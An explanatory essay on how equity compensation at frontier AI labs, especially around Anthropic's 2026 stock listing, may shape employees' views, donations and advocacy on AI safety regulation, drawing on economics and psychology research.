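# AI Lab Employees with Equity as a Political Constituency in AI Safety Regulation

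## What equity do AI lab employees hold, and why call them a constituency?

Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares, options or stock units in the employer. The value of that equity depends on what investors expect the company to earn, and lawmakers can change that expectation by regulating how labs test, release and sell their models. Many of the same employees take part in the debate over that regulation. They sign open letters, give money to candidates and safety organisations, and occasionally resign in public. Some of them want stricter rules for their own employer.

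People with rare knowledge of the technology therefore also stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on how governments treat it. A conflict of interest is a private stake that could sway a judgement owed to others, even if it never does. By that definition, most lab staff who advise the public about AI rules have one. Whether the stake changes what they do is a harder question. It became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq and several thousand employees gained a public market for their equity.

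### From grant to cash

Suppose an engineer joins a private lab when its shares are worth $10 each and receives 40,000 stock units. Each unit is a promise to deliver one share later, free of charge. The units gradually become the engineer's own on a vesting schedule. Under a common four-year schedule, an engineer who leaves before the end of the first year gets nothing, while one who stays gets 10,000 units after twelve months and 2,500 every quarter after that.

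The lab could have granted options instead. An option is a right to buy a share at a price the company sets on the day of the grant, here $10. If the shares later reach $50, 40,000 options are worth $1.6 million and 40,000 stock units are worth $2 million. If the shares fall to $8, the units are still worth $320,000, but nobody would pay $10 a share to use the options. Options pay off only if the share price rises, which is why young companies tend to prefer them and larger ones tend to move to units. For years OpenAI gave staff unusual "profit participation units", which were a claim on future profits rather than shares, before it moved to ordinary stock in its 2025 restructuring.

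Vesting doesn't produce cash by itself. Private companies often add a second condition to stock units, so that the units turn into shares only when the company goes public or is sold. They do this mostly because the United States taxes the units as wages when they become shares, and an employee who isn't allowed to sell the shares could not use them to pay the tax.

Before a company goes public, its employees usually sell shares through a tender offer, an organised sale to investors. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. Suppose after two years the engineer's lab holds a tender at $30 a share, waives the second condition for the units on sale, and lets people sell a fifth of what has vested. The engineer sells 4,000 of 20,000 units and receives $120,000 before tax.

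In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. In tender offers before mid-2024, OpenAI had let current staff sell up to $10 million each but limited some former staff to $2 million. It then promised both groups the same limit. In Anthropic's first staff sale, in 2025, people with two years' service could sell up to a fifth of their equity, to a maximum of $2 million each.

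Suppose the engineer's lab lists on a stock exchange at the end of year three, at $50 a share. The engineer has 26,000 vested shares left and 10,000 units still to vest. A lockup bars insiders from selling for a period after the listing, so that heavy staff selling doesn't push down the price. If the lab releases a tenth of the vested shares early, the engineer can sell 2,600 for $130,000. The engineer has then turned $250,000 of equity into cash over three years and still has $1.67 million that depends on the lab's share price.

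Even after the lockup, staff of a listed company can't sell whenever they like. Insider-trading law forbids them to trade on important information that the public lacks, and a researcher who has seen the test results of an unreleased model may well have some. Many therefore use a preset selling plan. The employee sets the dates, amounts or prices of future sales while they have no inside information, and a broker carries out the plan regardless of what the employee learns later. US rules require directors and officers to wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first sale, and other employees to wait 30 days.

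Employees who keep their shares risk losing money, and politics is one source of that risk. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, listed about six months before the US midterm elections of November 2026. According to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, employees who kept their shares had already seen the price fall sharply before an "election-driven sell-off" hit technology stocks as a whole.

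### Google DeepMind is different

Google DeepMind staff receive stock units in its parent, Alphabet, rather than shares in Google DeepMind itself. Alphabet has more than 180,000 employees and earns most of its money from advertising. It has traded publicly since 2004 (as Google until 2015), so employees can sell their stock the day it vests, except during periods when the company forbids trading. They don't have to wait for a tender offer or the end of a lockup.

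The link between AI regulation and personal wealth is also looser at Alphabet. A rule that halves the value of a company's frontier AI business would wipe out half of its shareholders' money if the company does nothing else, but only a twentieth if that business makes up a tenth of a larger group. Nobody outside Alphabet knows what fraction of its value rests on frontier models, and the fraction was surely higher by late 2026 than a few years earlier. Still, it is clear enough that Alphabet's shareholders would lose a smaller share of their money than shareholders in a company that only builds frontier AI.

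Alphabet is also a large shareholder in a competitor, Anthropic. On the day of the listing, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Google owns about 14% of Anthropic and Amazon nearly 15%. Nolan (2026) had valued a stake the size of Google's at roughly $135 billion in June. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic reached in November, it is worth about $210 billion. A rule that hurt only Anthropic would still cost DeepMind researchers something, though very little each.

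### How much money is involved

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, compared with OpenAI's $852 billion in March. On 26 October Anthropic filed publicly for a listing. An amendment of 10 November proposed 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Demand pushed both figures higher, and on 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83. The underwriting banks bought another 147 million under their option, bringing the offering to 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion, when Anthropic (2026) closed it on 20 November. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million of those shares, for just under $2 billion. The rest were new shares, and the company received the money from them.

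Anthropic began trading on 19 November under the symbol ANT. The public offering was the biggest on record and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

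Roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of this, or about $44 million each, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That total may include the seven co-founders, who each own about 240 million shares, according to the filing cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, their stakes are worth about $20 billion each and $139 billion together. If the $232 billion includes them, the other employees average about $17.5 million.

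The lockup terms offer a rough check. The November amendment allowed up to 316 million shares to be sold from the first trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Those shares belong to current and former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers, and the early release is capped at 10% of the group's shares under lockup. If 316 million is the full 10%, the group holds around 3.2 billion shares, worth about $262 billion at the offer price. Current staff, excluding founders, could plausibly hold $232 billion of that, so the higher average looks more accurate. Individual holdings differ widely from the average, because somebody who joined in 2021 will have many times more than somebody who joined last spring, and part of the total may not have vested.

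On these numbers, staff own roughly 15% of Anthropic, about as much as Amazon does. If the $232 billion reflects the offer price, each $1 rise in the share price adds about $2.8 billion to the value of their stake, and the first day of trading added nearly $40 billion.

Anthropic's employees can't yet sell most of their equity. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported before the filing that the company was considering longer lockups than usual. After the first 10%, more of the locked shares can be released in four steps, again subject to caps and other conditions. EconoTimes listed these as days 27, 48, 62 and 76 from the date of the prospectus. Counting from 18 November, those dates are 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. In early December 2026, Anthropic's staff are rich and can sell some of their shares,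 with more due to unlock within weeks.

OpenAI's employees are still waiting for the company to go public. OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted the registration papers for a listing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). By 1 December it had moved the expected date to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In the meantime it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. Until the listing, employees depend on the company to arrange sales of their stock, which is valued at the price the last group of investors agreed to pay.

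### Do Anthropic's employees have votes that matter?

Anthropic separates voting power from financial ownership. Shares usually carry both, so employees who own 15% of a company might have a say in how it behaves. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a listing, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
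|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff, co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust doesn't choose | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | None |
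| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only "certain limited matters" | None |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, whom the company describes as financially disinterested. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Anthropic gave these trustees, who own no stock, the power to choose most of its directors, and so at least acknowledged that owning stock might affect judgement.

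Employees' ordinary Class A votes give them almost no influence over shareholder decisions. Anthropic warned in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Employees could have more influence in two cases. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, and employees are a large block of those holders because Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N. The Class F share also disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

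Class E is the most relevant share class here because employees hold it as employees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. If so, overruling the trust, which is the main formal check on Anthropic's management, requires the support of both the founders and the employees.

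This seems plausible. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described failsafe provisions that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Giving employees a class vote would be a natural way to rebuild that mechanism now that the company's ordinary shares belong to the public. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported from the filing that Anthropic also planned for the possibility of the trust's Class T stock going away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

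But this reading remains unconfirmed. The cover page of the S-1 limits Class E to "certain limited matters" without naming them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's guide to the share classes, describes a vote on "specified protections", which could equally mean a power to block changes or a power to make them. The charter from before the listing doesn't support the reading either. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reviewed that charter in early October and found no provision that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into common stock required the trust's own consent, and loops could only presume that the unpublished trust agreement contained an override. It seems safest to say that Anthropic's employees have their own class vote on some protected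 questions, and that this vote, combined with the founders', may extend to the trust.

Even the weaker version is unusual. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C stock, which has no votes at all.

### What makes a group a constituency

A constituency here means a group with a shared stake in a policy and some means of pressing for it. Sugar growers are the standard example. A quota on imported sugar costs each household a little and earns each grower a great deal, so the growers hire lobbyists while the households don't notice. The economist Mancur Olson developed a general theory of such cases in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that small groups with a lot at stake per person tend to organise better than large groups with little at stake per person.

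Lab employees fit the first half of the definition well. The policies in question are mostly state measures so far, and four come up repeatedly. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, adds yearly independent audits from 2028. All four bills cover the companies whose stock these employees own, though how much such laws could cost shareholders is disputed.

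Five thousand employees are too few to swing an election with their votes, especially since many live in and around San Francisco and some are not US citizens, but their money could. The 316 million Anthropic shares that became eligible for sale in November were worth $26 billion at the offer price, while total spending on the 2024 US federal elections was roughly $15 billion. Most of the $26 billion will go to taxes, houses, index funds, or charity under the donation pledges that many staff have made, and some will stay in Anthropic stock. Even a small fraction of it would be a lot of money in politics.

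Employees also have technical knowledge that legislators need. A legislator who wants to find out whether a testing requirement is workable can ask few people who neither work at a lab nor hold stock in one. Lab employees are also hard to replace, which gives them some leverage over their employers that a sugar grower's farmhands don't have.

Lab employees are less organised than the word "constituency" suggests. Growers have an association with an office and an agreed position, but lab staff have no comparable body to represent them as shareholders. They act through letters, donations and group chats that form around one issue and then dissolve. They also disagree with each other. Two researchers with identical grants may want opposite things from the same bill, one because of the share price and the other in spite of it, or both for reasons unrelated to money. Their equity gives them a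 common exposure to policy, but how far that creates a common interest, let alone a common view, is an open question.

The group's boundaries are also unclear. Former employees keep the shares they have earned, and Anthropic's lockup applies to them on the same terms as current staff, so someone who resigned over safety and now campaigns for regulation may have as much at stake in the share price as the colleagues who stayed. A DeepMind researcher who sells every Alphabet unit on the day it vests has little stake beyond the units yet to vest.

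## How could owning shares change an employee's view of safety rules?

Employees with shares sometimes oppose rules that cost their company money, but some costly rules raise its share price. When a rule would lower the share price, an individual employee may have little to gain from fighting it, but may still come to think worse of it without noticing why.

### A shared stake rarely leads to action

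Suppose a bill would cost each of 5,000 lab employees $200,000. If the bill fails, all of them keep the money, including those who did nothing to stop it, and one more volunteer hardly changes the odds of defeating it. Each self-interested employee therefore leaves the work to the others. Olson concluded from such reasoning that large groups don't act on a common interest unless somebody forces members to contribute or gives those who do a separate reward. Farmers who joined an early American Farm Bureau, for example, got priority for help from the county's agricultural adviser.

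In a small group, one member may gain enough from success to pay for the campaign alone, and the rest benefit without paying. Olson thought this explained why particular industries lobby so well. The typical trade association in American metal products had between 24 and 50 members, and there are fewer frontier labs than that, so the labs should find it fairly easy to organise, while their thousands of employees should find it hard.

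Employees with equity may not need to organize to protect their financial interest. Olson counted stockholders, rather than employees, as the members of a corporation, and expected the corporation to serve them. Lab staff with equity are both, so when their company lobbies to protect its valuation, they benefit as stockholders without signing a letter or donating money. The lack of a shareholders' association for lab staff is therefore poor evidence that nobody is defending their financial interest.

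Olson's theory is less able to explain employees who spend their own money on AI policy, especially to support rules that could make them poorer. He accepted that altruistic people might act together for a common goal, but thought this usually had no practical importance. The economist Albert Hirschman's work is more helpful here. He distinguished exit, leaving an organisation, from voice, trying to change it, and added that loyalty makes people slower to leave. He first treated voice as a cost, because it takes time, effort and perhaps money. His later article on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes situations in which this cost becomes a benefit. An engineer who donates when success is unlikely may value taking part as well as winning.

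### Why a company might want a costly rule

So far the rule has been bad for shareholders. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that such rules are the exception, and that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They may want subsidies, price controls or measures against substitute products, but Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of new firms, because subsidies attract competitors who want a share of them. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

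A rule can also look like a safety measure while protecting an older industry. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. Road damage can't explain the difference, since a load does the same damage however many stations the truck serves.

Economists now associate Stigler's article with "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. A ProMarket essay on the article's fiftieth anniversary criticised Stigler for overclaiming. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version seems more useful for AI. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains that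 rules can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. For example, drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and a big company can afford this far more easily than a small one. Finding that a safety rule helps incumbents therefore doesn't settle whether the rule is good.

Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), describes how he came to a similar view while reviewing proposed regulations for the US government. He had expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove expensive rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. Yandle compared them to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars on Sundays because the closures send them customers. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds. Such laws are easiest to pass when both groups want them, because the Baptists give politicians a public reason to vote for what the bootleggers need.

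In the AI debate, one person can be both a "Baptist", who supports a rule on moral grounds, and a "bootlegger", who profits from it. A researcher may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also own stock in a company that would gain from a licensing system. Outsiders can't tell from her support for the system which motive is stronger, and she may not know either. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude", and it is too crude to settle this question. It can identify who would gain from a rule, but those people may still support the rule for some other reason.

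A rule can help a leading company even if it raises that company's costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a dominant firm with many small competitors. The small firms produce until the cost of one more unit equals the market price, so a rule that raises this cost reduces their output and pushes the price up. The leader gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a testing rule adds $4 to the cost of the small firms' last unit and $1 to the leader's average cost. If the market price rises by $2, the leader earns an extra $1 per unit. The price rises more when customers have few alternatives, and not at all if they would all leave at the slightest increase.

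Salop and Scheffman also found that a rule can raise profits across an industry when it raises every company's costs equally. This requires barriers that keep new companies out, customers who won't buy much less at a higher price, and a rule that adds more to the cost of the last unit than to the average cost. Prices follow the cost of the last unit, so companies can raise prices by more than the rule adds to their average cost.

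Critics of the labs suspect something like this. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported the question of what the companies had to gain from their warnings. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, noted that the warnings come as cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the American labs' commercial advantage. But even under this theory, not every AI rule helps incumbents. SB 1047, SB 53 and similar state measures targeted large developers, so their direct costs fall on the leading labs and largely spare small challengers. A leading lab's shareholders might still benefit if their company already does most of what a law requires and its large competitors don't. An employee would have to read the bill closely to know whether it threatens the value of her shares.

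### How equity could undermine safety advocacy

Employees with equity stand to lose money from a rule or company decision that would clearly lower the share price. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a LessWrong post, points out that even the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. These evaluators could therefore lose huge sums by raising the alarm, so the post recommends paying them in cash.

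Owning shares could bias an honest employee's judgement without her noticing, whereas an evaluator who hid a dangerous result to protect her shares would know she was being dishonest. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed experiments on how wishes affect thinking and concluded that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. But they search their memory selectively for facts and rules that would supply one, and don't realise that a different wish would have led them to different facts. Kunda called the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from two other psychologists.

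Suppose a researcher owns shares that could lose value if a model's release is delayed, and her test suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model could help someone build a weapon. She remembers that an earlier test of this kind gave a false alarm, that the sample was small, and that a competitor will release something similar next month anyway. All of this may be true. But if her shares had stood to gain from a delay, she might have remembered instead that the last model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown.

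On Kunda's account, strong evidence still forces people to accept conclusions they dislike, so equity should distort judgement most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is for the risks of future AI systems. Expertise may not protect against this, because experts have more facts to choose from when they justify a conclusion. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists basic open questions about how motivated reasoning works. Even without a complete theory, it is reasonable to worry about an evaluator who would be $1 million richer if the model passes.

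Employees who quit typically lose their unvested equity. Hirschman generally assumed that leaving was easy for people who felt no loyalty and that speaking up was hard. For a lab employee with two years of vesting left, both are hard. The unvested shares might encourage her to stay and argue, but they might also keep her quiet, since her employer decides on promotions and can fire her before the shares vest.

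### How equity could discipline safety advocacy

But owning shares could also give an employee a financial reason to check the safeguards and to report a colleague who skips them. If most of her savings are in her employer's stock, she would lose much of them if the company's model caused an accident that led to lawsuits, a ban or the loss of its customers. An employee on a fixed salary could find another job, but a shareholder would lose past earnings as well.

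High stakes can also make people think harder. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who faced consequences for being wrong, or who had to justify their judgement to others, often reasoned more carefully and relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. Researchers usually produced this effect by making mistakes more consequential without making any one answer more attractive. Equity also makes mistakes more consequential, but it gives employees a strong reason to prefer the answer "the model is safe to sell", so these experiments can't show which effect would be stronger at an AI lab.

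Having to justify a judgement reduced people's bias only if they knew about the requirement before they saw the information. This suggests that if a lab wants outside reviewers to question its release decisions, it should tell its evaluators about the review before testing begins.

Owning shares also gives employees a reason to find out what a safety rule would cost. Take a law that requires 30 days of testing before each release. An engineer knows details that a policy analyst might miss, such as whether the tests need 30 days, whether every minor update counts as a release, and how many people would have to stop other work. If she expects the cost to reduce the value of her shares, she will look for a cheaper test that finds the same faults, which could improve the rule. She could also use the same knowledge to weaken the rule, or to write one that her own lab passes easily and its rivals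 fail.

People tend to believe someone who argues against her own interest. If an employee with millions of dollars in stock asks for a rule that would lower its price, she is either sincere or mistaken about her own interest. But listeners have to agree that the rule would lower the price, and Stigler's and Yandle's work on how firms can benefit from regulation gives sceptics reason to doubt that. Sceptics may think the rule would keep competitors out, or that frightening warnings make the product sound more powerful and so more valuable.

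An employee with no equity avoids this conflict. Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could kill everyone, had been there for four months, and his equity would have started vesting after six. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation (*Scoop*, 2026). Giving up the stock removes a reason to doubt his sincerity, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. An employee who keeps her shares and argues for an expensive rule might be better informed after several years in the job.

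*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) disputes the claim that warnings about AI are a commercial invention. It cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher. Alexander adds that the lab leaders now giving such warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. This is good evidence that equity didn't create the concern, but much weaker evidence that equity doesn't affect which rules employees favour. Someone who has sincerely feared AI for 20 years can still come to see the rules her company finds acceptable as the most sensible ones.

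### When other people bear the harm

Owning shares gives an employee only a limited financial reason to avoid disasters, because she can't lose more than her shares are worth. Suppose a risky release has a 99% chance of raising the share price by 10% and a 1% chance of causing an accident that bankrupts the company and does $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. An employee with $4 million in stock would have $4.4 million if the release goes well and nothing if it doesn't. On average, the release makes her $356,000 richer and does $10 billion of damage to everyone else. Even with perfect information and no bias, she would have a financial reason to favor it.

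Some harms fall on outsiders rather than the company. If a model makes fraud cheaper or puts translators out of work, the victims may have no legal claim, and the company may earn money from the same use. Equity gives staff no reason to prevent such harm unless it could damage the company's reputation. Employees with options have even less to fear from a bad outcome than those with shares, since an option can't lose more value once it is worthless.

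Equity seems most likely to make employees careful about accidents that are bad enough to hurt the company but small enough for courts, customers and markets to survive and respond, such as data leaks or dangerous medical advice. It probably wouldn't make them more careful about a slow loss of human control over AI systems, especially if they could sell their shares before anyone noticed. Equity also adds no reason to prevent human extinction, since extinction would kill employees whether or not they owned shares, and no share price would matter afterwards.

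An accident at one lab could also lower the share prices of other labs if investors expected governments to restrict all of them. Employees of a careful lab would then have a financial reason to want strict rules for labs that take less care.

### What does a $4 million stake do to one person's choices?

Suppose an employee holds $4 million in shares, and a proposed rule would cut the company's valuation by 5%, costing her $200,000. She is considering giving $1,000 to a candidate who supports the rule. If her donation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding whether the rule passes, it lowers the expected value of her shares by $2. If she is willing to give up $1,000 for the cause, another $2 is unlikely to stop her. She wouldn't give $1,000 to the rule's opponents to protect her shares either, because that would save her only $2 on average.

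The same employee could also delay a product because she isn't satisfied with its safety tests. Suppose the delay has a 50% chance of reducing the company's value by 1%. A 1% fall would cost her $40,000, so her expected loss is $20,000, or 10,000 times the effect of the donation. Her colleagues would also lose money, and some of them would probably complain to her. If Anthropic's staff together hold about $232 billion in equity, the same delay there would cost them an expected $1.16 billion.

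The numbers are invented, and the delay would cost her nothing if the share price recovered before she could sell. Still, the difference between the two choices is so large that quite different numbers would give the same result. Equity may therefore influence what employees do at work more than what they do in public politics, although the public can see their donations but usually not their decisions about releases.

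The largest shareholders, however, can have enough at stake to justify a large political donation on selfish grounds. If a rule cut the value of Anthropic's stock by 5%, a co-founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $1 billion. A donation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the rule would then have an expected value of $1 million to that founder. Olson described this situation in small groups, where one member gains enough to act alone.

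The $2 figure also doesn't fully measure the effect on an ordinary employee's opinions. She may dislike the thought of losing $200,000 even if she can't do anything about it, and the selective search for reasons that Kunda describes requires only that she prefer one conclusion to another. She might come to believe that the rule is badly written and donate accordingly, without ever thinking about her shares. A biased political opinion loses her almost no money, so she has little financial reason to examine it. The example is therefore evidence against calculated self-interest in ordinary employees' donations, but it doesn't rule out unconscious bias.

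### What should later evidence show?

If equity affects their views, lab employees should prefer rules that bind every lab over restraint by their own lab alone. A lab that delays a model by itself may lose customers to its competitors, while a common rule delays them all. But someone who cares only about safety would often have the same preference, because a pause by one lab does little good if another builds the same system. Comparing companies would be a better test of whether equity matters. Alphabet's share price depends less on frontier AI than Anthropic's does, so if money is the reason, the preference should be weaker at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic.

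Employees who own shares are also likely to favor rules that hurt rivals more than their own employer. Staff at a lab that keeps its models private might support limits on open-weight releases, while staff at a lab that publishes its models might prefer limits on the size of training runs. Researchers could test this by asking people at several labs about the same proposed rules. If employees at each lab rate their competitors' practices as the most dangerous, technical evidence alone is unlikely to explain their answers. But some of them may have chosen their employer because they already agreed with its approach.

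After selling their shares, employees should become more willing to support expensive safety rules if equity had discouraged them from doing so, or less careful about accidents that could ruin the company if equity had made them careful. Anthropic's staged lockup releases let researchers compare the same people before and after a sale. But people who sell early may differ from those who wait, perhaps because they already plan to leave or to give the money away. Preset selling plans help a little, because a sudden change of opinion is unlikely to have caused a sale arranged earlier.

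Former employees will probably ask for stricter rules than current ones, because they no longer have a job or unvested shares to protect. But people with strong views on safety are also more likely to leave, which could explain the same difference. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* suggests that many such people have left, and that others may never apply. Former employees keep their vested shares, so the most useful comparison is between those who still own a lot of stock and those who own none. If both groups ask for equally strict rules, the job probably constrained them more than the equity did.

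## Does owning stock change how people vote, donate and report wrongdoing?

If a survey found that lab employees with a lot of equity donate to the same candidates as their chief executive, there would be at least three possible causes. Owning shares of any kind may change how people think about politics. Owning shares in their own employer gives them a reason to protect that company. And some people support their boss's candidates whether or not they own shares. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately and in different groups of people, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

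### Owning any stock

People who buy shares tend to be richer and older than people who don't, so comparing how the two groups vote can't isolate the effect of owning shares. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning Israeli and Palestinian financial assets to likely voters before Israel's 2015 election. They gave these voters an incentive to trade actively for up to seven weeks and sent them no political messages. The people who received assets shifted their votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process.

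Direct self-interest doesn't explain this, since one vote couldn't noticeably change the value of anyone's assets. Jha and Shayo found that the participants had instead become less opposed to concessions. Owning shares could likewise change a lab employee's opinion of a rule, even though her own donations hardly affect the share price.

The experiment's main weakness for this purpose is that participants had a reason to trade, and therefore to follow prices and news. Owning shares without paying attention to them might have no effect. The experiment also doesn't show which way lab equity would influence someone. Peace was plausibly good for both Israeli and Palestinian assets, whereas a strict AI law could lower a lab's share price by raising its costs or support it by preventing a disaster.

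Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2016), in *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, studied a larger and less artificial change. In Finland, some customer-owned companies became publicly listed, which made tens of thousands of people shareholders without their having chosen to buy shares. The vote share of right-of-centre parties in the affected areas then rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper expressed the result as a 1.3% to 3.1% rise in the right-of-centre vote following a 10% increase in the share-ownership rate.

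These figures describe areas rather than individuals. If a quarter of an area's voters had received shares and only they had changed their votes, a 2-point rise in the area would mean an 8-point rise among the new shareholders. But their neighbours may have changed their votes too, and something else in the same areas may have contributed to the rise.

The comparison with customer-owned companies that converted without listing their shares suggests that new wealth, easier access to cash and tax incentives can't fully explain the change in votes. One explanation, from the earlier version of the paper, is that the listing made people more conscious of being shareholders. If so, Anthropic's listing could affect employees who have owned their equity for years, because they can now check its price every few minutes. But this is a guess about a very different group of people, and people who vote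 for the right don't necessarily oppose AI regulation.

### Following the boss

The best evidence on donations comes from US election records, which name the employer of anyone who gives a candidate more than $200. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang, 2017) uses these records to compare chief executives' donations with their employees' at 2,181 large and medium-sized listed companies between 1999 and 2014. On average, a company's employees together gave a candidate $784 per two-year election cycle. If the chief executive also supported the candidate, the employees gave $1,468 more, or almost three times as much in total.

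This could mean that employees and their chief executive want the same things. The head of a coal company and its engineers may both dislike a candidate who promises to close coal mines. So the economists looked at what happened when the chief executive changed. Only 16% of the candidates whom a new chief executive supported had also received money from the previous one. Before the change, employees gave an average of $911 to each candidate the outgoing chief executive supported and $330 to each candidate the incoming one supported. Afterwards, they gave $413 less to each of the outgoing executive's candidates and $1,322 more to each of the incoming executive's.

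The pattern also held in 302 cases in which the outgoing chief executive had died or was at least 65, which makes it less likely that political trouble at the company caused both the replacement and the change in employees' donations. The effect was about a third smaller among people who donated both before and after the replacement, so part of it came from changes in who was donating.

When a chief executive retires, employees still have their shares and still work in the same industry, but many of them start donating to different candidates. Some donations that seem intended to protect employees' investments may therefore reflect the chief executive's influence instead.

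Murray Energy, a coal company whose chief executive often asked employees to support Republican candidates, is an extreme example. None of its employees had donated to Rick Perry's presidential campaign before the chief executive held a fundraiser for Perry in September 2011. Immediately afterwards, they gave close to $100,000. A former employee later sued, claiming the company had fired her for not donating to the chief executive's candidates. The Federal Election Commission split 3–3 and didn't investigate.

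Babenko and colleagues couldn't tell whether employees generally follow the chief executive because they feel pressure or because they learn something useful, but one finding supports the second explanation. Where the previous chief executive hadn't donated, about 70% of a new one's effect on employees' donations came from employees who had given to candidates of more than one party. Employees who had given only to the opposing party didn't change their donations. A chief executive's choice may therefore act as a recommendation to people who haven't made up their minds. It could also partly make up for the lack of organisation Olson expected in large groups, since employees no longer have to work out for themselves which candidates matter to the company.

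I expect this to matter at frontier labs, because AI policy doesn't divide neatly along party lines and few engineers know where each candidate stands on it.

A lab's founders are also unusually prominent in the debate. Employees with firm views of their own, including many safety researchers, would be less likely to follow the founders.

Employees don't always seem to serve their own financial interests when they follow their chief executive's lead on political donations. Babenko and colleagues found 398 households whose members had at least once donated to rival candidates for the same office, so their money largely cancelled out. In election cycles when the chief executives of the members' employers backed rival candidates, 49% of these households did too, compared with 28% in other cycles.

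In the version published in 2020, the economists also reported that share prices rose more when candidates supported by the chief executive won than when candidates supported by employees won. Employees' donations therefore seem to serve shareholders less well than the chief executive's do. This is consistent with ordinary employees donating mostly for reasons other than the share price, though the study compares candidates rather than colleagues with different amounts of stock.

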